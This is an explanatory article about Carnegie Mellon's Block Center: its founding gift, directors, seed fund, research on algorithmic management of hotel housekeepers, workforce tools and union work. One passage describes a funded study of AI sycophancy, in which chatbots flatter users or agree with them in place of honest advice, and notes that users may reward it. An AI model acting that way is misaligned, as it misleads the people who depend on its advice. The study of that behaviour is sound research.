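# Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society and its AI policy research

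## What the Block Center is, who runs it and where it sits in Carnegie Mellon

The Block Center for Technology and Society is a research and policy center at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. It is part of Heinz College, the university's college of information systems and public policy. The center studies how new technologies, particularly artificial intelligence (AI), affect work, organizations and public policy, and tries to get that research to policymakers. It makes small grants to professors, runs fellowships for students and holds forums where researchers and policymakers meet. Most of the professors associated with the center hold positions elsewhere in the university, so it is hard to say what the center itself has done.

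### The gift and the mission

On February 22, 2018, the university announced a $15 million gift for the center from Keith Block, then a senior executive at Salesforce, and his wife, Suzanne Kelley, a vice president at Oracle. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Launches Block Center to Examine Societal Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes it as the "lead" gift, a fundraising term for a large early donation that others may add to. Block earned two degrees from Carnegie Mellon in 1984 and started his career at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. He later ran Oracle's North American sales and consulting business, and moved to Salesforce in 2013.

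Block had been a university trustee since 2014 and had long sat on the Heinz dean's advisory board, according to a letter that Farnam Jahanian, then the university's interim president, wrote to the campus the same day (Jahanian, 2018). The letter lists Block as vice chairman, president and chief operating officer of Salesforce, while the news release lists him as co-chief executive; the university may have updated the release later. Block has since left Salesforce and founded Smith Point Capital, an investment firm. Kelley is still at Oracle, according to the Block Center.

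In *Brave New World*, an article for the trade publication Inside Philanthropy, Scutari welcomed the gift as a sign that some donors were taking job losses seriously. He also noted that the university's release spoke of "the future of work" and never used the word "automation", although automation is central to some of the products Salesforce sells. That wording is a matter of public relations, not evidence that the donors steered any research. Neither donor is on the center's current list of staff and advisers. Still, the center studies the effects of the kind of technology its founders made their careers selling, and one of them was a trustee of the university when he gave the money.

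The center's first subject was the future of work. Carnegie Mellon wanted it to study how people at every skill level would earn a living as technology changed, and expected this research to complement existing programs in smart cities and the science of learning.

The center gives 2019 as its founding year, although it was announced in February 2018. The university doesn't seem to have explained the gap in print. Most likely, the donors committed the money in 2018 and the center opened in 2019. The 2018 release is in the future tense throughout: the university *will* create the center, and the center *will* employ researchers. When the first faculty director left in July 2025, Carnegie Mellon thanked him for "more than five years" of leadership, which also suggests a later start, since counting from February 2018 would give more than seven.

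The center now aims to study the economic, organizational and policy effects of new technologies, to develop policies that spread the benefits more widely, and to promote the use of advanced technology to meet social and economic needs. Jahanian's letter contains the first two aims almost word for word, but not the third. Something close to the third had appeared by 2023, when the university described the center as asking how AI and data analysis could serve the social good. A center that promotes the use of a technology has a stake in what its own studies of that technology find. Many university centers are in this position, but it is a reason to read the studies themselves and not only the center's summaries of them.

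### A small staff and a long list of affiliates

The Block Center's current team list has six people: the director, a senior associate director, a program manager who also coordinates policy work, two postdoctoral researchers and a master's student on a policy fellowship. According to the 2018 release, the center would "employ researchers", and it does, but apart from the director, only the two postdoctoral researchers hold research posts.

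Besides its staff, the Block Center has six advisers. Four come from outside Heinz College: the philosopher Alex John London, the computer scientists Tom Mitchell and Jodi Forlizzi, and Lorrie Cranor, who directs CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. The other two are Kirsten Martin, the dean of Heinz College, and Ananya Sen, an associate professor there.

The center also has 115 affiliates, who are professors and other experts employed by their own departments at Carnegie Mellon and partner universities. Four of the six advisers are also affiliates. Joining appears to be easy, since the center invites anyone interested to write to its senior associate director and lists no duties or conditions. The number of affiliates is therefore a better measure of how many people are willing to be named on the center's website than of how much research the center produces.

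With a team of six, the staff can mostly fund, organize and publicize research and events. The Block Center's *Tech Policy Forum* (2026) lists programs that include fellowships, research talks, academic conferences, policy forums and a seed fund for early-stage faculty research. The center's more modest activities include Tech Takes, a monthly contest that pays $250 for the best short student reflection on an issue in technology.

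### The directors

Until recently, a faculty director and an executive director shared leadership of the center. The faculty director, a professor, guided the research and the center's dealings with policymakers. The executive director, an administrator, ran its operations. The two roles overlapped somewhat, since the executive director was also supposed to help set strategy.

Ramayya Krishnan, a professor of management science and information systems, was the founding faculty director. He was already dean of Heinz College when Block and Kelley made their gift. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*, he became interim dean in 2008 and dean in 2009. He held the post until mid-2025. In August 2023, when the university hosted officials and company leaders to discuss managing the risks of AI, it identified him as dean, as faculty director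 of the center and as a member of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body. When Krishnan spoke to government, he could therefore be speaking as a dean, as the head of the center, as a federal adviser or as a scholar.

Steve Wray, whose background was in regional economic policy, became executive director in February 2023. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Steve Wray Named Executive Director for CMU's Block Center*, he came from Econsult Solutions, a consulting firm in Philadelphia, and had earlier run the Economy League of Greater Philadelphia and advised a Pennsylvania lieutenant governor on policy. He also had a master's degree in public management from Carnegie Mellon. Technical.ly, a news site that covers regional technology industries, reported that the job took him back to his hometown after more than 20 years away. He was a sensible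 hire for a center that wanted state as well as federal officials to listen to it. The current staff list includes no executive director, and its most senior administrator is the senior associate director.

Krishnan gave up both posts in the summer of 2025. He returned to the faculty, where he planned to keep working on some of the center's projects and on AIMSEC, a research center that the university runs with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for testing AI systems. Kirsten Martin succeeded him as dean on July 1 and became the center's interim faculty director that month. Martin studies the ethics of technology and business. She came from the University of Notre Dame, where she had directed the Technology Ethics Center from 2021 to 2023, and had previously chaired a department of strategic management and public policy at George Washington University.

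The current director is Michael Luca, a professor of economics, technology and policy at Heinz College. Crow (2026) reported his appointment on September 28, 2026, in *Tech policy is at a crossroads*, a Technical.ly column on recent job changes in Pittsburgh. The center had posted its own announcement by then. Its biography of Luca gives no starting date, but he must have taken over between July 2025 and late September 2026, probably nearer the end of that period, since Crow treats the appointment as news. An older Carnegie Mellon University page still lists Martin as interim faculty director, which is out of date.

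Luca's title is simply "director", and there is no executive director, which suggests that the university has dropped the old division of labor, at least for now. He is also the first person to run the center without being dean of Heinz College at the same time. Without a whole college to look after, he may give the center more attention, but he may also have less power.

He studies the economics of technology, especially the design of online information environments, or roughly how the way a website presents information affects what people see and choose. He also has an appointment in the university's machine learning department and has advised the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organization that applies behavioral research to policy. He told Crow that society needs a clearer view of what a policy does once it is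 in force, and that he hopes the center can provide it. This suggests that the center will measure the effects of existing rules, and perhaps issue fewer general statements of principle about responsible technology.

The first big event of the new period, the center's second Tech Policy Forum, fits that reading. The center held it in Washington on September 29, 2026, on recommendation algorithms, the systems that decide which videos, products or posts a user sees next. The panels covered political discourse, young users, and ranking and competition between platforms. The subject is very close to Luca's field and some distance from the future of work. But the event was on the center's website by August 5, and Ananya Sen led it. One forum organized by a colleague is weak evidence of a change of course, and the seed fund's next few rounds of grants will be better evidence.

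### The neighbors

Carnegie Mellon has several other bodies that deal with the ethics and politics of AI. The closest to the Block Center is the K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies, which predates it. The law firm K&L Gates gave the university $10 million in November 2016. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates, CMU Create $10 Million Endowment To Study Ethical Issues* (2016), most of the money went into an endowment for one senior and one junior professorship, three doctoral fellowships and an international conference every two years. Smaller funds support undergraduates.

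The initiative asks ethical questions about what is fair, how a system affects a person's autonomy, and who should answer for the harm it does. The center was founded to ask economic and practical ones, about who gains and loses from a technology and what a government could do about it. Their recent events reflect this difference. The center's forum in September brought in scholars of media and politics to talk about platforms, while the initiative's conference of November 5, 2026, was about AI in medicine. Carnegie Mellon University's *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists a bioethicist and the president of the Mayo Clinic's data platform among the speakers. The two bodies' subjects still overlap a good deal, and fairness in hiring software, for example, belongs to both.

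An endowed chair pays for a person, who works on whatever he or she thinks important for as long as the endowment lasts. The center, by contrast, spends part of its money on projects through the seed fund, so it has to keep choosing which ones to support.

The Block Center and the K&L Gates initiative overlap mainly in their people. The first holders of the K&L Gates chairs, in 2018, were Illah Nourbakhsh and the design scholar Molly Wright Steenson. Alex John London and Hoda Heidari, who works on machine learning and its social effects, now hold the chairs and lead the initiative. London has also been the Block Center's chief ethicist, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet Our Team of Experts and Honorees*, and is now one of its advisers. Heidari is an affiliate of the center. She also co-founded the Responsible AI Initiative and co-led it until 2025, according to West Virginia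 University's *Hoda Heidari*.

Of these bodies, the Responsible AI Initiative has the least clear relationship to the center. Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI Initiative at CMU* describes a university-wide program based at the Block Center and supported by the School of Computer Science. Its faculty leaders were Forlizzi, Heidari and Rayid Ghani, who builds AI systems with government agencies and nonprofits. When the program began, Technical.ly described it as an initiative "out of" the center. The center later listed responsible AI as one of its own focus areas but still called it a university-wide initiative. The center's 2026 menu of programs does not include it.

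Carnegie Mellon also describes the center itself inconsistently. In 2023 it called the center "university-wide", but elsewhere it contrasts the "CMU-wide" K&L Gates Initiative with the "Heinz College-focused" Block Center. Both descriptions are partly right. The advisers and affiliates come from all over the university, but everyone who has directed the center's research has been a Heinz professor.

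Other university units overlap less with the Block Center. The Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology is the university's home for political science and international relations, and Marcellus (2026), in *CMIST's Continued Growth*, describes its concern as national security. In 2024 the university added a human-centered AI initiative led by Sayeed Choudhury, who heads the university's open source office. Carnegie Mellon lists Heidari on that team too.

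### Whose work is it?

Because the center shares so many people with other groups, one group's work can easily be credited to another. When the university announced Krishnan's departure, it said the center's work had helped shape federal guidance on AI and had informed labor policy, but it didn't name any documents. Checking a claim like that requires finding out who did the work and who paid for it.

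Some work is plainly the center's own because its staff organized or wrote it, such as the written summary of the September 2026 forum. The center paid for other work, such as a professor's study that began with a seed fund grant. Those findings belong to the professor, and the center can take credit for choosing and backing the project. Other work belongs to an affiliate, and the center only reports it. For instance, the Block Center's *Responsible AI* includes among its news items a Washington conference on how to evaluate generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request). The K&L Gates Initiative sponsored that conference and organized it with partners outside the university. The center's visible connection to it is that Heidari and London have ties to both the center and the initiative.

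Some work is hard to credit to either the center or its affiliates. The same page describes "AI 101", a program that teaches labor unions, journalists and officials about AI, as part of the Responsible AI Initiative. The center housed that initiative, but professors with posts in other parts of the university led it, so the center shares the credit at most. Forlizzi's work is even harder to attribute because she is an adviser to the center, an affiliate and a former leader of the initiative. When the center reported that she had briefed US senators on AI in the workplace, it introduced her as a professor in the School of Computer Science. Going by that description, the briefing was an affiliate's work, unless there is evidence that the center's staff or money supported it.

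## How the center chooses and funds faculty research

When the center makes a grant from its seed fund, it hopes that policymakers will use the results and that a larger funder will pay for the next step.

### From application to final report

The Block Center's *Call for Proposals* for the 2024–2025 round gives the fullest account of the rules, though some terms may have changed since. Researchers in any department could apply, and doctoral students could apply jointly with a professor. The center particularly encouraged junior faculty and people it had never funded. It suggested projects on the future of work, technology in local communities and responsible AI, but was open to other topics. Most of the money was for new research or a new direction in existing research, though a team could also ask for help with a conference or a software tool.

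Applicants had until October 1 to send a short abstract, a three- or four-page proposal and a one-page budget. They had to state their research question, explain what was new about their approach and set out a timeline for the year. The center also asked which policy organization might care about the findings and who might fund the work afterwards.

The center's faculty leaders and staff judged the proposals; the call mentions no outside reviewers. They considered scientific quality, fit with the center's priorities, the strength of the team, whether the plan and budget were realistic, and the likelihood of attracting more funding. They favored interdisciplinary teams and teams that included junior faculty. Applicants had to write about their influence on policy, but it was not a separate criterion.

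A team could request up to $80,000 for a 12-month project, and past grants had averaged about $50,000. The money could pay for students, postdoctoral researchers, data, travel and events, but not for professors' salaries, including summer salaries. The team had to send the center a brief update after six months and a final report at the end. The center did not promise to publish those reports, so the researchers' own papers are the best guide to what the grants produced.

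In a shorter version of the same call, the Block Center said it wanted policy insights "within a short time horizon" and also expected projects to lead to larger grant proposals. These aims can conflict because a city council may need an answer this year, while a national science funder may prefer a pilot study that raises questions for the next five years.

Since 2026 the center has also given the researchers who win its grants the title of Block Fellow, and some of their students the title of Block Student Fellow. *Block Announces 2026-2027 Seed Fund Projects and Fellows* describes each project as supported by a team of these fellows, but they are the grantees and their students, not extra help. The announcement mentions no separate stipend or duties.

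### The totals, and the money that followed

In its impact report for 2019 to 2024, the center says the fund spent $2.4 million and the average grant was $50,000. It claims "over 50 projects", but a graphic beside the text gives the figures 49 and 88. The 49 must be projects and the 88 faculty members, a little under two per project, because $2.4 million comes to about $49,000 each for 49 projects, close to the stated average, but only about $27,000 each for 88.

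The center's list of past grants, *Block Seed Fund Awards*, also supports the lower figures. It describes 56 projects from before the current round, counting renewals separately. Few entries have dates and some may be later than 2024, so the count doesn't show whether 49 or "over 50" is correct, but it is far below 88.

The center also counts AIMSEC, the university's joint center with NIST, among the results of its seed funding. Follow-on funding is some evidence of a project's value, because a second funder reviewed the work and chose to support more of it. But the center chooses projects partly because they seem likely to attract more money. If its staff predict this well, many grantees will win larger grants even if the seed money did not improve their chances.

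The obvious test would be to compare grantees with applicants who narrowly missed out. With so few grants, the result would be rough but still better than a list of successes. The center doesn't appear to have published such a comparison, and its calls and award announcements don't give the number of applicants.

A small grant probably matters most to a project that other funders would turn down. Felix Koenig, an economist at Heinz College, had that problem with his work on workplace safety, which he told the university some people saw as irrelevant because it wasn't developing a product. His account is one grantee's recollection in a promotional article, but it describes a real gap that a fund like this could fill.

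### Asking the public about AI

ParticipAI, a project led by the computer scientist Maarten Sap, started from the observation that experts and lawmakers make most decisions about AI, while the people it will affect have little say. Sap and his colleagues designed a survey to draw out ordinary people's views, tried it on 295 people, and described it in *Particip-AI* (2024).

Participants first imagined uses for two fictional technologies. "Tech-X" stood for near-future AI and "Tech-X 10" for something much more capable and further off. Each person then picked the use from their own list that AI would change most drastically and answered the remaining questions about it. They described its benefits, the harm it could do if it failed, and the harm people could do by misusing it. They also considered what would be gained and lost if nobody built it, and finally decided whether it should be built.

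Surveys about AI often omit the question of what would happen if a particular use were not developed. In this survey, participants' answers to that question helped predict whether they wanted the use developed. Participants thought more about personal life and society than about business, where much commercial development is concentrated. Some of the harms they raised, such as a loss of trust in institutions, were not on experts' lists.

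The participants judged ideas they had come up with themselves, so their answers are weak evidence of how the public would receive a product that a company or agency had already chosen. The survey is better for collecting hopes and worries than for measuring support for a policy.

Hong Shen's CommunityAI project dealt with algorithms that public agencies already use to help make decisions in services such as child welfare and subsidized housing. Agencies often use them without consulting the families concerned. Shen and her colleagues made "AI failure cards", which explain in plain terms how such a system can go wrong. They used the cards in homeless services to ask people how they coped with the system's mistakes and what they wanted done about them. The cards give people a particular failure to respond to, unlike a general survey.

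### What workers would give up for safety

*Willingness to Pay for Workplace Safety* (Anelli and Koenig, 2021) acknowledges the center's funding. It infers how much income workers would sacrifice for a safer job from how many hours people worked during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In March 2020 the US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. People who were still working part of the week could collect the full $600 if their earnings stayed below a limit, but lost all of it if they went over. The limit varied by state, so a worker earning $400 a week qualified in California but not in Arizona. Anelli and Koenig could compare people with the same earnings who faced very different incentives.

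The $600 gives workers a reason to cut their hours and get under the limit, and fear of infection gives some of them a second reason. If more people drop below the limit when COVID deaths rise nearby, the size of the increase shows how much the added danger bothers them.

The data came from Homebase, whose app records when small-business employees clock in and out. The sample had 6,861 hourly workers in 21 states, who earned $634 a week on average. In the earnings brackets around the limit, the $600 benefit shifted about 1 percentage point of workers per bracket from above the limit to below it. When workplace risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of variation), the shift grew by about 0.35 points. Dividing this increase by the original shift gives the estimate that workers behaved as if the added risk cost them about 34% of their weekly income, or $216.

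One standard deviation of risk was equal to 31.15 extra deaths per million workers per week. Dividing 34% by 31.15 gives roughly 1% of a week's income for each one-in-a-million chance of dying. Economists usually convert such results into the "value of a statistical life", which is the total that a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. Here it is

$216 ÷ (31.15 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ $6.9 million,

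which is within the range of $3 million to $13 million that Anelli and Koenig cite from earlier research.

The center's impact report gives the result as 9% of income for a 1 in 100,000 cut in the risk of death. That figure is meaningless without a time period, which in the paper is a week. For someone who earns $600 a week, 9% is $54, which implies a value of $5.4 million. A reader who took "income" to mean annual pay, or $31,200, would get about $280 million, more than 20 times the top of the usual range. The 9% is slightly lower than the 10% or 11% that the 2021 paper implies, so the center may have taken it from a later version.

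Carnegie Mellon made a worse mistake in *The Impact of COVID-19 on Workplace Health*, a news article about the study. It wrote that workers would give up 34% of their income to reduce their risk of death "by just 1%", but the correct amount is one standard deviation. If 1% meant one percentage point, a life would be worth about $22,000.

The paper is more careful than either summary. Anelli and Koenig ran the same test on workers whom the limit didn't affect and found no similar shift. They also compared neighboring counties across state borders, where local economies are alike but the limits differ, and the results were similar to their main finding. These checks make it unlikely that the pandemic's general damage to employment explains the pattern.

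The estimated dollar value of a life is less certain than the finding that workers responded to danger. The estimate assumes that only fear of death drove them, though illness and unpleasant safety rules probably mattered too. It also assumes that they knew the true risk, but survey data suggested that people overestimated it. When Anelli and Koenig used those beliefs instead of actual death rates, the value fell to $2.6 million. A regulator using the study would have to choose between the two values.

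In the same data, hourly pay rose by only about 11 cents when risk rose by one standard deviation. *Do Workers Undervalue COVID-19 Risk?*, a separate study using death certificates and national wage data, also found a small premium. Full-time workers earned $24 more a week in jobs with an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of dying from COVID, compared with $320 for the same risk of dying from other workplace causes. Anelli and Koenig argue that wages were slow to adjust, so they may understate how much workers minded the virus, and the change in people's hours supports this explanation. They estimate that full compensation would have taken about $6 an hour, while most of the big employers that offered hazard pay gave $2 to $2.50.

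When the center funded the project, the researchers planned to use their method to compare new, technology-driven jobs such as gig work with conventional ones. *Willingness to Pay for Workplace Safety*, the 2021 paper, provides the method and a price for COVID risk, but not that comparison. IZA, the network of labor economists that circulated the first version, lists the paper as forthcoming in 2026 in the *American Economic Journal: Applied*. A 12-month grant can produce a sound result, but policymakers may wait years for the reviewed version.

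### From pandemic relief to chatbots

The topics the fund supports have changed a good deal. Its earliest grants went to projects on gig work, bias in hiring algorithms, breast cancer screening and educational video. In 2020 it supported twelve projects, many of which responded to the pandemic, including a tool for finding bottlenecks in the supply of medical masks and an index of consumer spending. Later grants covered criminal sentencing in Pennsylvania, the electrification of transport and the effects of automation on hotel workers.

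As generative AI spread, it became the subject of many of the center's funded projects. Several projects also built on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems. Hoda Heidari's team studied how cities buy AI.

All six projects for 2026–2027 involve AI. Many of the earlier AI projects were about systems that institutions use to make decisions about people, such as which child welfare reports to investigate first. Four of the new ones are about people who use AI themselves, for advice or to get work done. Several deal with the workplace, but none is a study of the labor market, the center's original subject. Nine of the twelve researchers named, not counting students, don't appear in the list of earlier projects.

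Motahhare Eslami and Sap are studying AI "delegates" that communicate and act for a user, and how the person and the system adapt to each other over time. Sherry Wu's team is developing a way to measure how much of a shared piece of work came from a person and how much from an AI system. The measure could matter in disputes over cheating or copyright if both sides accept it.

Two projects have less to do with chatbots. Sarah Fox, Costa Samaras and Emma Strubell are working with communities in Pennsylvania on how to govern data centers and the energy systems that serve them. They plan to produce model ordinances and standards for what a developer should offer a community in return, so theirs is the project a local government could use most directly. Holly Wiberg and Peter Zhang are building a planning tool for rural health systems that want to treat more patients at home.

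The remaining two projects overlap. Tae Wan Kim and Taya Cohen will examine how managers make ethical decisions with advice from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They will compare models that give a verdict, models that encourage reflection and models that support the manager's existing preference.

That last behavior is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them instead of giving honest advice. In "The Supply and Demand of AI Sycophancy", John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann are studying when and why systems do this, and how it affects people's decisions about investments, purchases, fairness and public policy. The title suggests they will also study how much users want to be flattered. If users want flattery, a company that made its chatbot more candid could lose customers to one that didn't, and publishing the risks would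 not be enough to fix the problem.

Conlon and Schwardmann plan experiments with about 1,500 participants. If they divide the participants evenly among the four topics, each topic would have about 375 people. Even with only two kinds of advice, fewer than 200 people would get each kind. With groups of that size, the researchers can detect a moderate effect on people's choices but could easily miss a small one.

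## Studying how AI and automation change work

The center's first subject was the future of work. Besides making seed grants in this area, it has built a tool that estimates how many workers a region could supply to a new industry, worked with unions on the technology their members use, and taken part in retraining near Pittsburgh.

### Finding workers for a new industry

A company that builds a semiconductor factory in a region with no chip industry has to hire people who currently do something else. The center's Workforce Supply Chains tool estimates how many suitable people a region has and how many of them might move in a given year. Christophe Combemale, who teaches engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon, leads the project with Krishnan.

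The tool is the center's own work. Combemale, Krishnan and Wray say in *Workforce Supply Chains* that it was developed there, and two of the three have directed the center. The Block Center's *The Workforce Supply Chains Initiative* acknowledges some outside funding from the National Science Foundation, the Richard King Mellon Foundation and a robotics manufacturing institute. The center also relied on a researcher from another department, Combemale, who calls himself an affiliate and research collaborator in *Tools for Regional Competitiveness to Meet an Era of Labor Scarcity* (2023).

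The user picks an occupation from a list of more than 1,000 or enters a custom set of skills. The tool compares those skills with the skills of other occupations and scores how ready the people in each one are to switch. It drops occupations that score below a minimum set by the user. For the rest, it counts the people working in the user's chosen metropolitan area or state, or in the whole country, and gives their demographics and current wages, which an employer needs to see whether its offer would be a raise. It also estimates how many of these people change occupations each year and which skills they most often lack.

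In an article for Carnegie Mellon University, Combemale works through the case of electricians in the Pittsburgh area. More than 46,000 people there may have skills very similar to an electrician's. But he estimates that fewer than 3,000 of them change occupations in a year, and that any one occupation usually attracts less than 10% of those who move. In an ordinary year, then, the number who become electricians is probably below

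3,000 × 10% = 300,

which is less than 1% of the people who looked available at the start.

Accepting a looser match raises the pool to over 130,000 people, of whom over 8,000 change occupations each year. The larger pool includes less prepared people, and both groups move at about the same rate, roughly 6% a year. If the 10% limit also applied to the larger pool, the yearly inflow might reach about 800, though many would need training before they could do the job.

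The result depends heavily on how the tool measures similarity. In one of the initiative's papers, Nikhil George, Combemale, Krishnan and Rahul Telang take skills from job advertisements and use a language model to judge how close two occupations are. The model can recognize when two employers ask for the same skill in different words. The researchers also use résumés, which show the moves people made between jobs. But employers may advertise for more skills than a job needs, and people in manual trades are probably less likely than office workers to post a résumé online.

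In *Build It and They Will Come?*, Gonchar, Combemale and Krishnan (2024) apply this approach to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip-making. They put the investment committed to semiconductors and electronics at $231 billion and propose a way to check whether regions have the workers it requires. According to Combemale's article, the project also found that rural Pennsylvania has many of the skills that energy projects need, and that people in declining occupations could fill some of the jobs in building the electricity grid. It found that automation can reduce the number of workers a plant needs but make some of the remaining jobs harder to match with workers.

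The tool can't predict whether a particular person will take a job. Its yearly figures describe ordinary conditions, so a large employer offering much higher pay could attract more people than they suggest. It counts people by their current job, so it misses a trained electrician who now drives a truck, although the team plans to add past occupations. Two companies could also look up the same 46,000 people and each assume that all of them are available. Combemale and colleagues warn that parallel projects can exhaust a shared pool of talent. Neither their description nor the electrician example mentions licenses or apprenticeship places, which can delay a willing and capable recruit for years.

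The electrician article gives no margins of error and doesn't compare the estimates with anyone's hiring records. Until someone makes that comparison, the tool is most useful for ruling out plans. If a factory needs 2,000 electricians in its first year and the region usually produces 300, the company would struggle to hire enough even if the estimate were off by half.

The center has since turned to AI's effects on the labor market, and began a joint project on them in 2025. Laurence Ales, Combemale and Krishnan have also written a chapter on generative AI. They examine how the structure of a job's tasks helps or hinders the use of AI, which workers choose to use it, and where people might look for work if it displaces them. The Workforce Supply Chains tool is used for a question similar to the last one, but the chapter starts from the worker who needs a job.

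### Hotel housekeepers and the app that assigns their rooms

Carnegie Mellon University says the center has worked with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, since the center opened. The center's 2022 calendar lists two labor events. Jodi Forlizzi and Nikolas Martelaro appeared with three unions on a panel at the federation's convention in June, and a conference in October covered preparing the workforce of the future. The center held another labor conference in 2024.

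Its best-documented research with a union is about hotel housekeepers. Many hotels now use an app to tell housekeepers which rooms to clean and in what order, a practice that researchers call algorithmic management. Forlizzi, Sarah Fox and researchers from several other universities studied it with UNITE HERE, a union of hotel, casino and food service workers. For *Charting the Automation of Hospitality*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023) collected 320 papers, articles and reports but found little direct evidence in them about how these systems affected workers.

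In *Designing for Wellbeing*, Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2023) report on sessions with 75 housekeepers, all women and union members, between 2020 and 2022. The researchers held three 90-minute workshops with 69 people, followed by interviews, and then asked five especially skilled users to help redesign the app over ten weeks. The center and the National Science Foundation helped pay for the study.

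Before the app, a housekeeper got a list on paper and chose her own order. Most versions of the app took that choice away. Some sent women back and forth between floors with carts that could weigh 400 pounds. Housekeepers also had to record when they started and finished each room, type in requests and keep checking for messages. One said the front desk sometimes entered a request an hour late, which made it look as if she had ignored it and got her into trouble. Another finished a job, was assigned it again later and had to call the office to ask why.

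Union contracts often measure a day's work in "credits", and housekeepers could use the app's running count to show that a supervisor had assigned too much. But the count left out a lot of work, such as bringing towels to guests who had supposedly declined service.

The housekeepers also lost contact with other people. Supervisors who once explained in person why they were adding rooms could now add them without speaking to the housekeepers. Housekeepers liked "stayovers", rooms where the guest is staying another night, because these need less cleaning and offer a chance to talk to the guest. They got fewer stayovers when hotels cut back on daily cleaning. Because the hotels made that decision and were also short of staff at the time, the study can't show how much of the extra work or lost contact came from the app.

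In the design sessions, the women first asked for a button to refuse a room. When the researchers showed them a mock-up, the women said nobody could press it without risking her job, and a coworker would just have to clean the room instead. They suggested limiting refusals to cases such as overtime, where a housekeeper might have more choice. A general survey about workplace technology could easily have recorded the request for a button but missed these objections.

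Union leaders and analysts recruited the participants, many of whom were organizers or safety representatives and knew the app well. Housekeepers who knew it less well may have had a harder time. The researchers worked remotely because of the pandemic, didn't interview managers and couldn't see how each hotel had set up the software.

In May 2023, Spektor, Fox and colleagues spent three days at a unionized hotel on the West Coast. *Working Together* (2025) draws on interviews with 60 people there, including 37 housekeepers and several managers. The union contract let housekeepers clean their rooms in any order. The hotel's software had no direct setting for this, so the hotel gave every room the same priority, and a housekeeper could press "come back later" until the room she wanted came up.

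The contract let the housekeepers choose the order of their rooms again, but they still had to do the typing. One woman's phone ran out of power during her shift, so she wrote her rooms on paper. Another looked for a missing pillow herself because asking for it in the app took too long. Managers had good reasons to want the records. When a guest reported missing a suitcase, which he later found in the trunk of his own car, the app showed which worker had moved the bags, so the manager could ask that worker about it.

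The researchers interviewed people only in English, at one hotel that had welcomed them, and they don't claim to have measured the app's effect. But together the two studies are good evidence that the same software can be better or worse to work under depending on how a hotel sets it up.

The union has used the research in public. In October 2025 Aramayo, the president of one of its locals, told a Senate committee that the union had asked more than 100 housekeepers to record their assignments (*Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, 2025). One had to clean 11 rooms on two floors, and the software made her switch floors four times and wings three more times. He blamed managers' choices about the software and asked Congress to make it easier for workers to unionize. As an advocate, he presumably picked a bad case, and his statement doesn't give the number of similar ones. But his account matches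 what housekeepers told Proof News for *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*, in which one woman compared taking orders from a device to being a robot.

Aramayo also said that the union had negotiated about 100 agreements on technology. The research probably wasn't the main cause of these. The union had begun its technology program in 2018, and major Las Vegas employers agreed in late 2022 to let housekeepers choose the order in which they clean rooms, according to a news report that the Culinary Union reposted. The team's first paper came out in 2023. Union staff had taken part in the research before then and may have used what they learned, but they were already bargaining over the same problems.

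The research on automatic bartenders is much more limited. *Preparing hospitality workers and workplaces for the future of automation* (Forlizzi, 2022) lists a workshop on them with casino staff, alongside workshops on the housekeeping app and mobile ordering in stadiums. Forlizzi reports that physical work became more intense, workers had less time for the social side of service, and a lack of training frustrated them. But she combines the findings from all the workshops and doesn't give the number of participants, so it isn't clear which complaints came from bartenders. A separate news report, *In Las Vegas, foodservice workers push back on spread of tech* (Guszkowski, 2023), gives a better idea of what the machines do. At the Bellagio casino, they mix a drink when a cocktail server presses a button. The change dismayed one of the bartenders there.

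Nobody yet knows how common these experiences are across the country. The Russell Sage Foundation has given Forlizzi, Fox and three of their colleagues $75,000 for more interviews and a national survey of hotel housekeepers. If the survey reaches workers without a union, it will also help show how much the earlier findings depended on who took part.

### The film crews' contract

In early 2024 the center began studying how AI would affect the work of stage and film crews, at the request of their union, IATSE. The center's staff reviewed existing research, then organized groups of professors to consider technology, intellectual property and governance. They met several times with union leaders and produced a framework that the union could use in bargaining, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

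IATSE then reached a contract with the studios. The Directors Guild of America (2024) congratulated IATSE on tentative agreements on June 27, and Carnegie Mellon dates the memorandum of understanding to August. ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal* reports that the larger agreement covers about 50,000 people, from editors to make-up artists. Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024) reports that the deal protects workers from having to write AI prompts that would displace other covered employees.

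Carnegie Mellon mentions the contract right after the framework but doesn't say that one led to the other, and the timing gives little support to the idea. IATSE had published its own AI principles in 2023, as Below the Line reported at the time. By March 18, 2024, the studios and the camera workers' branch of the union were discussing AI in their talks, according to NewscastStudio's *IATSE talks streaming residuals, wages and AI with AMPTP* (2024). Hollywood's writers and actors had also gone on strike in 2023, and their negotiations with the studios had made AI a major issue.

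The framework may still have helped, because negotiators who understand which tasks a system can do are less likely to accept a clause that protects the wrong ones. But the center doesn't seem to have made the framework public, so outsiders can't check whether any of its recommendations ended up in the contract. The evidence supports only the claim that a large union wanted the center's advice and that the union's leaders spent time on it during an important negotiation.

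### Retraining and the National Academies report

The center's impact report also describes retraining in southwestern Pennsylvania. More than $1.4 million went to 18 partners for courses in robotics and manufacturing, and 815 people gained skills, according to the report. That is about $1,700 a person, which is cheap if the courses led to better jobs. But the report's figures only count participants, and don't show how many found work or earned more afterwards.

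The report's count of 30 national winners of the federal competition that provided the money also looks wrong. The competition was probably the Build Back Better Regional Challenge, for which the Commerce Department announced 21 winners in 2022. If so, the error makes the region's success look slightly less impressive than it was.

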